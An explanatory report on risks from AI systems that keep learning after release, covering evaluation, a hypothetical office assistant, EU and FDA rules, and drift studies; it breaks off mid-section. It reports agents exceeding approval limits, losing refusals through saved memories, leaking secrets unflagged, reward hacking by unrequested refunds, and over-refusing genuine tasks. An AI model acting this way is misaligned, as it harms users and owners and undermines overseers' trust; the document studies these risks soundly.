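# Risks from AI systems that stay connected to the internet and keep changing after release

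## AI systems that keep changing after release

Continual learning, which some sources call "continuous learning", is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour caused by what the system encounters in use. The change can be small, as when a chatbot keeps notes on its users, or large, as when a program keeps adjusting its own inner workings while people use it. Most methods for checking AI rest on the assumption that the system does not change after it is tested. An internet connection makes checking harder still, because the system then learns from material that nobody has checked and can act on what it has learned, for instance by sending an email or running a program.

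### Train, fix, test, release

A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar products, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to a given text. The developer sets the weights by training the model on a large amount of text, then adjusts them further, partly with human feedback, so that the model behaves acceptably. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint, tests it and, if the results are good enough, releases it. The weights do not change after release. Praising an answer during a chat does not alter them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

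Fazl Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), explains why it matters that a model stops changing before release. An evaluator, such as a government's AI safety institute, tests the model and writes a report on its abilities and risks. The report is useful because the public later gets the same model. When developers want to change the model, they train a new version, test it and release it, and the old report no longer applies.

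*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's state as everything in it that can change and affects its behaviour, including its weights, stored notes, tools and instructions. The system draws its answer from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the state and x is what the user types. In a frozen system, which carries nothing over from one use to the next, z starts at the same value every time, so the distribution depends only on x. Two people who type the same question may get different answers, since the system picks its words partly by chance, but the odds are the same for both of them and do not change over time. A tester who finds that a frozen model declines 98 of 100 harmful requests can therefore expect roughly that refusal rate for every user on any later day, provided the requests are of a similar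 kind.

Fixing a model's weights removes one source of error in testing, which is that the model can change after it is tested. The test can still be poor, because testers can try only a small part of what users will type. According to the 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many existing techniques for evaluating models and making them behave as intended also assume a single static base model and do not suit one that keeps changing.

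### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort learning systems by the part that changes.

At the lowest level, the system adapts within a session (one conversation). If a mother tells a chatbot that her daughter cannot eat nuts, every recipe it suggests afterwards leaves them out, but the information is gone when she opens a new conversation. All the familiar chatbots work this way. A system that does only this is still frozen in the sense given above, because it carries nothing over between conversations. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the word more strictly and don't apply it to any system that adapts, even during a conversation. There is some reason for the stricter use, since long conversations can already weaken a model's safeguards.

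The next level adds a memory store, where the system saves text or data to read again in later sessions, while its weights stay unchanged. When the mother comes back a week later and asks for a birthday cake recipe, the system gives her a nut-free one without being reminded. This level is also widely used. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein, November 2026) reported that ChatGPT keeps details about its users and what they look up, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback through a feature called "auto memory". Files of saved instructions and searchable document collections also belong to this level.

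At the highest level, the weights themselves change in response to use. For example, Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor, learns from which suggestions people accept and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Cursor Tab has a single narrow task. For general-purpose models, this kind of learning is still mostly confined to research.

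Pacchiardi and colleagues limit their scheme to changes that happen on their own as a system is used. They exclude new versions that a developer releases and extra training that a user orders, because someone decides to make those changes.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report that a leading provider continuously changes the weights of a general-purpose model from live use. The direct statements about this are from earlier in the year. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from early 2026, stated that no frontier model had this capability, and in June Patel complained that the large labs were discarding what their models could learn from real work. In late November, Patel (2026) still said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning capabilities. This supports the same conclusion,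 though it isn't specifically about weights. Providers disclose little about how often they update their models, so the absence of a report is only weak evidence.

The most likely partial exception is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports that Musk announced a version with weekly improvement cycles on 17 February 2026, and AIgazine reported that the cycle draws on live user data. Neither source is strong (Basenor is a shop's blog), and neither establishes whether the weights change every week. If xAI prepares and releases new weights each week, Grok follows the old sequence, only faster. It would be continual learning in the full sense only if use changed the model without xAI preparing and releasing a new version.

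Companies have practical reasons to limit how they change a model's weights after release. Changing weights takes far more examples than one user supplies. Patel argues that this is why the weight-learning products shipped so far all learn the same thing from millions of people. If a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget parts of its original training, according to Transformer. Updates could also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, because that behavior depends on the same weights as everything else.

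Commercial pressure, however, favors systems that keep learning after release. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that a system that learns nothing from its mistakes is often no better on its 500th day than on its first. Systems can keep notes, but these help only to a limited extent. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) compares today's systems to a series of saxophone students who each try the instrument once and leave written advice for the next beginner. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents (AI systems that take actions through tools, such as browsing or running code) that learn continuously from their own experience. This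 is still a goal, with no sign of a product so far. Patel sketches a scenario for the end of 2027 in which an AI works beside someone for a week, receives a thumbs up, and then absorbs the week's lessons into its weights.

### What makes one learning system riskier than another

The level alone says little about the danger. Three further properties matter at least as much, and each is a matter of degree.

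Changes to an AI system after release are bounded if something limits how far the system can differ from the version that evaluators tested, and unbounded otherwise. Change is tightly bounded, for example, if an assistant can only save notes to a two-page file that is wiped every Friday. A system whose weights update indefinitely can in principle change without limit. A size limit is only a partial safeguard, though, because even a very small file can hold an instruction to trust every caller.

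If an AI system stores what it learns as text, a person can open the file, find the bad entry and delete it. Nobody can reliably do the same once a lesson is in the model's weights; the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the attempt to brain surgery. Memory stores are not always readable either. Some save the model's internal numbers instead of words, and a text file that has grown for a year may be so long that nobody will read it.

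**Shared or separate learning.** An instance is one running copy of a system. Each instance may have its own memory store or weights, or all instances may share them. When learning is shared, a mistake picked up from one customer spreads to all the others, and someone who manipulates one instance can affect them all. However, there is only one system to test and repair. When instances learn separately, the damage stays local, but after a month the product has become thousands of slightly different systems, and testing one gives only limited information about the others. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how such systems change over time instead of a snapshot at release.

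The risk is greatest when a system does general work and its changes are unbounded, opaque and shared by many instances. Cursor Tab learns opaquely and for all its users at once, but it only suggests edits to code, and a programmer accepts or rejects each one. The same learning method would be far riskier in an agent with access to a mailbox and a bank account.

### The internet connection as two channels

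An internet connection is easiest to assess as two channels. One brings in material such as web pages, search results, email and messages from other AI systems. The other lets the system act, for example by sending a message, placing an order or changing a shared document. Even a tool meant only for reading can send out confidential information, because a search query can contain it.

What a system reads online matters more once the system can learn from it. Developers choose the text they train on and can remove what they don't want, but nobody does this for the web pages an assistant opens while it works. A false or malicious page affects only one session if the assistant doesn't change after release. An assistant with a memory store may save a note from the page that affects its work weeks later, even if the page no longer exists. It can then act on that note in ways that are hard to undo,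 such as making a payment or sending a letter.

The system's outputs also help determine what it learns from next. Customers reply to the emails it sends, and their replies become its next input. The system may also choose its next input by deciding which page to open or which tool to use. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such loops to make its development harder to predict than if it learned from a steady stream of inputs that it could not influence. Their argument is theoretical and draws on the mathematics of chaotic systems; they offer no measurements from commercial products.

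A system's state also includes its tools and permissions. A deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use) may connect an assistant to a payment system after it has been tested. The assistant can then do things that no test covered, even though it has learned nothing new.

### Three months in an office

In a hypothetical example, a bathroom fittings wholesaler with forty employees starts using an AI assistant on 1 March. The assistant reads and sends email, looks things up on the web and keeps a file of notes, but its weights never change. The office manager approved it after testing it for two days. In those tests, it refused to send the trade price list outside the firm unless a manager agreed, and it asked before confirming any order above £500.

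In March the sales staff grow tired of the questions. One of them tells the assistant that a hotel chain has had the price list for years and that there is no need to ask. The assistant rightly makes a note of this. Two colleagues give similar instructions about two other customers. In April the assistant checks delivery dates on a supplier's website and finds a notice that the supplier cancels any order the buyer doesn't confirm within an hour. It adds this to the file, which is now near its maximum length, so it condenses the contents. It merges the three customer entries into one rule that existing customers may have the price list, and it turns the supplier's notice into a general rule to confirm orders without delay.

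In May, a customer who bought a single tap two years ago asks for the price list, and the assistant sends it. The same week, it confirms a £2,300 order while the manager is at lunch.

Nobody at the firm changed a setting, the developer released no new version, and no attacker was involved. If the manager repeated the original test on a fresh copy of the assistant, the copy would pass. This is also about the mildest case there is, because the change is bounded, readable and confined to one instance, and anyone who thought to open the file would find the two lines. Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a harder case, also invented, in which a coding assistant called CodeBot learns what satisfies its users through changes to its weights, so there is no file where someone could read what it has learned. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose,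 so over thousands of exchanges CodeBot becomes more willing to give way to anyone who objects.

People who govern such a system may be dealing with three different things: the system that was approved, the system in use, and the part that needs correcting. Suppose a manager approves an office assistant on 1 March, when its notes file is empty. By May, the staff are using an assistant with months of notes, and another firm's copy of the same product has changed in different ways. If a fault appears, the correction may have to be made in one office's file, in a memory store shared by many offices, or in weights that the developer has since carried over into a newer version. The system also keeps learning while someone traces the fault. The assistant that the manager approved now exists only as a saved copy. Restoring that copy would bring back refusals the assistant had since dropped, but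 it would also erase everything useful the assistant had learned, and it would not retrieve a price list already sent to a stranger.

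## Deciding which rules apply and who is responsible

When the wholesaler's assistant sends the price list to a stranger, several parties have contributed to the mistake. A member of the sales staff told the assistant not to ask, the firm gave it access to email, and the developer built a memory that condenses its own notes. Deciding who is responsible requires first knowing which rules apply to the assistant, and most AI rules suit products that do not change after release.

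### Rules written for a finished product

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers what would happen to these rules if general-purpose models began to learn from their users. Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, admits that this is speculative. Learning from users could give a model a new capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or change how it tends to behave, such as by restoring a bias that the developer had removed.

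Lawmakers cannot test every model, so they use the computing power spent on training as a rough sign of capability when choosing which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53, a 2025 California law, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. If a model keeps gaining abilities in use, its training compute indicates only what it could do at release. There would also be at least as many models as users, which Wilf-Townsend thinks could end regulation by model.

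Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the computing power used to train a model is already an imperfect guide to what it can do. A model with unchanged weights can do more when given more computing time per answer, better tools or restricted data. They expect continual learning to widen this gap, but they still want rules for models alongside other kinds of rules. A threshold based on training compute errs mainly by missing smaller models, which may start below it and improve without regulators noticing, whereas a large model does not fall below it by learning. The threshold is therefore still useful for finding the biggest developers, but not for finding the most dangerous copies.

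Audits can also go out of date when a model keeps changing. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a model gives little help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. A pharmaceutical company then uses the model every day for a year, and its copy gradually learns laboratory skills. The audit was correct about the January model, but it no longer describes the company's copy. Wilf-Townsend adds the case of a user who permanently weakens the developer's safeguards, on purpose or by accident. This danger seems nearer, because teaching a model a new skill takes many examples.

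AI laboratories currently know the most about their models and decide what the models can do, which makes them the obvious target for regulation. If ordinary use changes a model, part of that control passes to people who cannot test the model and may not know it has changed.

### The insurance agent's tool

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the problem with an example from insurance. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for insurance work and sells the result to agents. One agent uses the tool for some time, unintentionally changing it until it discriminates illegally against clients.

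The developer can argue that its model did not discriminate, and that two other businesses have changed it since. The software company can argue that its version did not discriminate either when the agent bought it, although it chose to adapt a general model to an industry with well-known discrimination risks. The agent caused the change, but did not intend it and probably could not have noticed it. If the agent has 200 clients, 20 of them from an ethnic minority, and the tool quotes those 20 people 5% too much on average, nobody could easily tell this from chance, because premiums vary for so many legitimate reasons. The software company might see the pattern in the pooled records of a thousand agents, but only if their copies had all learned the same bias.

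Wilf-Townsend does not choose between the developer, the software company and the agent. A common principle in accident law puts liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That points at least partly to the developer and the software company, since they decide whether the tool may learn from an agent's work and what it may learn. The agent's only low-cost precaution was not to use the tool. Deliberate misuse is easier to judge, and Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users responsible if they change a model to make it do something illegal. Even then, it is unclear what the developer owes for selling a tool that was so easy to change, and suing the user achieves little if nobody can find them or they cannot pay.

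European product liability law gives part of an answer. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any ability to keep learning after release, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely by showing that the fault arose later. But the directive compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the insurance clients, who paid too much, would have to rely on other law, such as the law against discrimination.

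Some scholars would rather regulate the companies that develop AI, through their safety policies and internal practices, than individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning causes problems for this approach too, because such rules focus on what a company does during development and the important changes may come later. Goemans and colleagues, however, include company-level rules among the remedies for weak model-level rules. How well company-level rules work depends largely on where the model runs. If the developer hosts every copy, a regulator can require it to supervise the copies' learning as part of its normal practice. If the insurance agent's copy runs on a computer in the agent's office, the developer may never see the change, and company-level rules can govern only its earlier decision to sell a model that learns.

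### Change under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Before release, the provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. *Article 3* of the Act (European Commission) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts, as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new and requires another assessment. If someone else makes the modification, they become the provider.

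Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether there is one if the department only retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.

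The European Commission's *Article 43* has a special provision for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them. In effect, the provider clears a range of future behaviour instead of a single version. The Act sets no figures for this range, but in a hypothetical case, the provider might document that the recruitment tool may adjust how it weighs experience against qualifications, provided that its accuracy stays above 85% and its shortlisting rates for men and women stay within three percentage points of each other. If the gap later reaches four points, the provision no longer covers the change.

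Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, because a broader one leaves fewer changes to reassess later. Under Article 43, providers can also carry out the assessment without an outside body for recruitment tools and most of the other sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The same company may therefore set the limits and judge whether its product has stayed within them.

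Small changes are another difficulty because they can add up. A shift of 0.2 percentage points a week hardly matters, but after a year the total is more than ten points. The European Parliament's negotiating version of the definition of "substantial modification" covered "a modification or a series of modifications", according to the text in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The final definition mentions only "a change". Schnurr suggests that the authorities could periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though they would have to weigh this against the extra work for companies.

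It is also unclear who has modified a system if nobody decided to change it. Suppose the insurance tool prices health cover, which the Act treats as high-risk, and the agent's everyday use pushes it beyond the documented limits. If this counts as the agent modifying the tool, the agent becomes its provider. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider then loses that status for this system. The original provider must still supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give the new provider access for testing. A company whose system was not originally high-risk can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. On this reading, a two-person insurance agency could take on a manufacturer's duties. Wilf-Townsend worries about this kind of shift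 from expert to inexpert hands.

### Feedback loops and monitoring

The Act has a separate rule for feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect what it learns next. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a shop's recruitment tool rarely shortlists older applicants, the shop will hire few of them, and a tool that learns from those hiring decisions may then learn to treat older people as unsuitable. The rule is sensible but narrow. An office assistant that keeps acting on its own mistaken note about confirming orders is also in a feedback loop, but the rule may not apply because few people would call the note biased.

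Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, including data on its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act describes this monitoring as key to dealing promptly with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Separate provisions cover reporting serious incidents and withdrawing dangerous products.

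Schnurr's paper uses a hypothetical hospital to show why interaction between AI systems matters. One system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. Its provider releases an update, within a plan declared in advance, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly people. A second system uses the risk score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. Their makers tested both with the old scores, so the ward alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm system and the update was probably not a substantial modification.

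These duties have little practical effect so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the same dates for the feedback-loop rule. Articles 43 and 72 are outside the postponed sections, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

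The Act applies to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 could argue that the tool's design stays the same however much it learns after release. The regulation does not make clear whether that argument would succeed.

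General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, which Schnurr summarises, someone who modifies such a model may become its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines set an indicative threshold for this: the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A single customer's use would almost never come near that. Far less training might still make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the threshold could miss the kind of change that learning from users seems most likely to cause.

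### Medical devices and the update problem

The most developed attempt to regulate software that changes is in medicine. Suppose a regulator approves software that reads chest X-rays, and the software then learns from new patients. If every change needs a new approval, the software can hardly learn, but if none does, the approval soon refers to a program that no hospital is using. Babic and co-authors named this the "update problem" in 2019. Regulators mostly avoided the choice by approving only "locked" software, which always gives the same result for the same input.

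The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2019 that manufacturers describe changes in advance. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published detailed guidance two years later. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

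The FDA expects such a plan to contain:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough to test, which also states whether the change will happen automatically and whether it will be the same on every device;
- a protocol for making the changes, which covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update to users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both singly and together, and of how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

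A hospital might buy a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different from the old machine's. The plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain its pneumonia software on the new images, test it on 2,000 others not used in training, and release the update only if it still finds at least 92% of the pneumonia cases. If the manufacturer also wanted the software to detect lung cancer, it would have to submit a new application, because that is a different purpose.

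Babic and co-authors wanted regulators to prioritize monitoring risks in use over planning future changes. Critics of the 2019 proposal objected that it offered little detail on monitoring and left much of the work to manufacturers. Planning and monitoring are both worthwhile because even a change that goes to plan can cause trouble. A doctor who has learned when to distrust the software may misjudge it six months later, even if it has improved.

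### Systems whose uses nobody can list

A change control plan works for the pneumonia software because the software has one purpose, its answers are right or wrong, and its maker can say in advance what will change. None of this is true of the wholesaler's assistant. It answers customers, orders taps and looks up delivery dates, and next month somebody may ask it to draft a redundancy letter. Because it is not a high-risk system, nobody had to carry out a conformity assessment. The closest equivalent was the office manager's two days of testing.

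Schnurr argues that general-purpose systems usually lack an assessed starting point for comparison with later versions. Their purpose can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. Personnel staff may start by asking a general assistant to summarise CVs and later ask it to compare the candidates. An agent may also carry out a high-risk task on its own as one step in a larger job. Schnurr considers the current rule on changes of purpose badly suited to such cases.

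The method does work for products with a narrower purpose. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and it can write a plan for that tool much as a device maker would. For a general assistant, it might be more practical to list what must stay the same. The wholesaler's assistant could be free to learn customers' names and favourite suppliers, while the rule about asking before any order above £500 is stored where the assistant's memory cannot affect it. An update gate, a check that a change must pass before it reaches users, could enforce some of these limits. But such a list protects only what somebody thought to include, and the manager would have had to foresee that a note about three customers could turn into a rule for all of them.

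### Whether existing duties are enough

Schnurr argues that routine changes should generally not count as substantial modifications, partly because providers have to monitor their high-risk systems anyway. If the definition were too broad, companies might put off repairs and improvements to avoid the paperwork of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series the paper belongs to, but the argument is reasonable. Still, reassessment need not mean starting again, because the EU's general guide to its product rules, which Schnurr also cites, does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a modification has not affected.

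Relying on monitoring makes sense only if there is a usable log of changes. For a memory store that contains text, a log can show who gave an instruction and on which day the assistant turned three notes into one rule. When the weights change, a log can record only the date and the data behind each update, and the developer has to test the model to find out what it learned. Somebody also has to read the log, which is part of the provider's job for a high-risk system but was nobody's job at the wholesaler. Existing duties may therefore be enough for a narrow, high-risk product whose changes are readable, but they offer very little protection for a general assistant that learns by changing its weights.

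### The privacy cost of watching every copy

If each user's copy develops differently, regulators may want to examine the copies one by one. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for this kind of continuous monitoring and warns that it could raise real privacy concerns. Someone who reads a year of an assistant's notes may find a child's nut allergy, a customer's unpaid bills and a draft letter of resignation. Asking every copy the same test questions would be less intrusive, but it would miss much of what only one copy had learned, and the answers could still reveal personal details.

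Regulators could instead restrict how developers let their models change, another possibility Wilf-Townsend mentions. This would require much less surveillance of users, but it would rule out some useful learning.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act address part of this conflict. Checking whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently usually requires knowing which clients belong to which group, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to use it where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For deployers, it specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Providers and deployers may use the data only if other data would not be sufficient. They must tightly control access to it, not pass it on to other parties, and delete it once the bias is gone. The insurance agent could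 therefore use clients' ethnic data to check the tool for bias, but apparently could not send that data to the developer, who would be much better able to carry out the check.

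## Estimating how behaviour changes as the system learns

The AI Act and the FDA allow providers to set limits on how far a learning system may change, but providers first need some idea of how far it is likely to change. Change from the behaviour measured before release is usually called drift. Since 2025, several research groups have estimated drift by letting AI systems learn from ordinary work and then retesting them. The systems almost always became less safe, but the measured declines range from about 2 to 45 percentage points. Much of that range comes from the choice of test, so interpreting a result requires knowing how the experiment was designed.

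### Separating memory from everything else

Counting a system's mistakes each month does not work as a measure of drift, because the count also depends on what the system is given to do. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an email assistant run on 1,867 emails from a single mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The assistant saved what it read, and its total of unsafe replies rose over time. The total also rose for a copy with no memory, so the rise alone is not evidence that memory was to blame. As Enron approached collapse, its staff sent more emails and wrote about more sensitive matters, which would have given any assistant more chances to make a serious mistake.

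The researchers then kept the requests the same and changed only the amount of memory. They fed the assistant the first 200 messages, froze its memory and gave it a fixed set of 40 requests. They repeated this after 400 messages, 600 messages and so on. Each time, a memoryless twin (the same model with the same settings) answered the same requests. They counted a failure as memory-induced only if the assistant's answer was unsafe, the twin's answer was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the assistant's memory.

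Let U(x, ℓ) be 1 if request x produces such a failure after ℓ messages, and 0 if it does not. The memory-induced failure rate is the average over all N requests:

q(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ U(x, ℓ)

If the system fails in this way on 12 of 40 requests after 2,000 messages, q(2,000) = 0.30. The requests never change, so a rise in q cannot come from harder requests.

### Changes in memory alone

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight kinds of memory on Enron mailboxes and on two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. In the simulated offices, the failure rate rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for memory designs that keep messages for a long time and search all of them for anything relevant, but stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that relies on recent messages. The rates on the Enron mailboxes followed the same pattern but were lower, at 0.05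 to 0.15. The rise mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the amount in memory seems to matter more than the order.

Nobody was attacking these systems. In one example from the paper, an assistant reads that one employee will receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarises this as a rule that severance for European staff is between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, which nobody has approved. The wholesaler's assistant made a similar mistake when it merged notes about three customers into one rule.

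The researchers also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms whose agents work on the user's own computer and keep their memory in ordinary text files. They replaced passwords with unique strings and filled the agents' memory with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated, harmless work. They then gave the agents 20 everyday programming jobs and checked automatically whether a string turned up in an answer, a file or a log. In all seven combinations of model and platform, leaks became more frequent as the memory grew, and no agent ever pointed out the problem. The leak rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 (two of the 20 jobs) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (six jobs) on SecLaw.

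The rates for the office assistants are too high to use as forecasts. To make the effect easier to see, the researchers built a stress set from requests that had already caused trouble for at least one memory design. The rate also rose on randomly chosen requests, but it was lower than on the stress set. The judge, an AI model that labelled answers as safe or unsafe, also labelled too many as unsafe. People who checked 855 pairs of answers confirmed only 81 of the 161 failures that the judge had attributed to memory, and found none that it had missed.

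These errors might create a false upward trend, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that they cannot because they raise every point on the curve equally. The judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe answers that used memory but only 5% of those that did not, so a larger memory might also mean more false alarms. The evidence for a rise is stronger on the Enron mailboxes, where the judge nearly always agreed with the human reviewer about whether an answer was unsafe, and in the test with the hidden strings, which needed no judge.

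Memory can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents built on seven models completed harmless tasks and saved short descriptions of how they had done them. For each new task, an agent looked up the three most relevant descriptions. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an agent carried out, rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful tasks. The increase was 6 to 14 percentage points on one set of web tasks, 2 to 7 on another, and 3 to 12 on household tasks in a simulated home.

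A long prompt can itself affect how a model behaves, so the researchers ran a control. They removed the saved experience and made the agent's general instructions longer by the same amount. On the first set of web tasks, this brought attack success almost back to its original level:

| Model | Before learning | With saved experience | Longer instructions, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
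| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues then read cases where an agent had switched from a safe answer to an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had followed a saved description of how to do something, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. Such descriptions cover how to finish a task but not when to refuse one. Agents that looked up more descriptions at a time were less safe. In runs of up to 800 steps, no model returned to its starting level of safety.

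In real use, an agent would also receive some harmful requests. When the researchers added 50 of these and let the agent save its refusals, attack success rose much less. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse some of them. For example, an office assistant that remembers rejecting a fraudulent invoice might start rejecting genuine ones.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest decline in refusals. Its coding agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When it could read these strategies, it refused 54.4%. This is a fall of 45 percentage points, though the paper calls it a 45% reduction. The attack success rate rose by less, from 0.6%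 to 20.6%, because the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack for the remaining quarter of requests.

The agent's weights had not changed, so removing the strategies would have restored its original behaviour. Keeping them while making the agent more careful was harder. When the researchers told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%. The 45-point fall in the refusal rate was measured in one agent on one set of requests, so it is better read as an example of what can happen than as a typical result.

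A customer service agent in the same study learned to offer refunds that nobody had requested. It saved what it had done in each conversation and how the customer had rated it, and refunds tended to earn high ratings. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a signal without achieving what the signal is meant to measure. The company wanted satisfied customers, but the agent learned to get good ratings by giving away the company's money.

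Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds to find out when its behaviour changed. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. A single event may therefore be enough to change how a system with a memory store behaves, and a good test result from last week may already be out of date. The evidence for such sudden changes is thin, because it comes from one simulation in which each test request accounted for ten percentage points of the safety score.

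The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history in which a bad habit had brought good ratings. Leading models followed the history in more than 60% of cases, but no model behaved unsafely without any memory. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), which also used prepared memories, removing the memory made unsafe answers much less common. These tests show that a misleading history can mislead an agent, but they cannot measure how often ordinary work produces such a history, because the researchers supplied it.

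### Changes in tools, instructions and workflows

A workflow is the series of steps a system follows to produce an answer. Shao and colleagues used a program that tries out different workflows and keeps the ones that solve the most coding problems. After 20 rounds, the best workflow produced three independent answers and combined them into one. With this seemingly harmless change, the system's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step tended to select the most detailed answer. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. The system was already weak at the start, when it refused just over a third of the requests.

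Agents can also write small programs as tools and reuse them later. Shao and colleagues tested this behaviour in 25 cases, and eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of them. The agents were even worse at rejecting malicious tools fetched from the internet. The study did not include a comparison with an agent that had saved no tools, so the 65.5% figure measures carelessness with tools, which may or may not increase as an agent learns.

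*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, using pairs of personal assistants that were identical except that only one could learn. Depending on the test, the learning assistant could change its operating instructions, how it handled memory, or its tools. It first did tasks that encouraged it to be faster, more thorough or more consistent. The researchers then switched off learning and gave both assistants new tasks, all of which they could complete safely.

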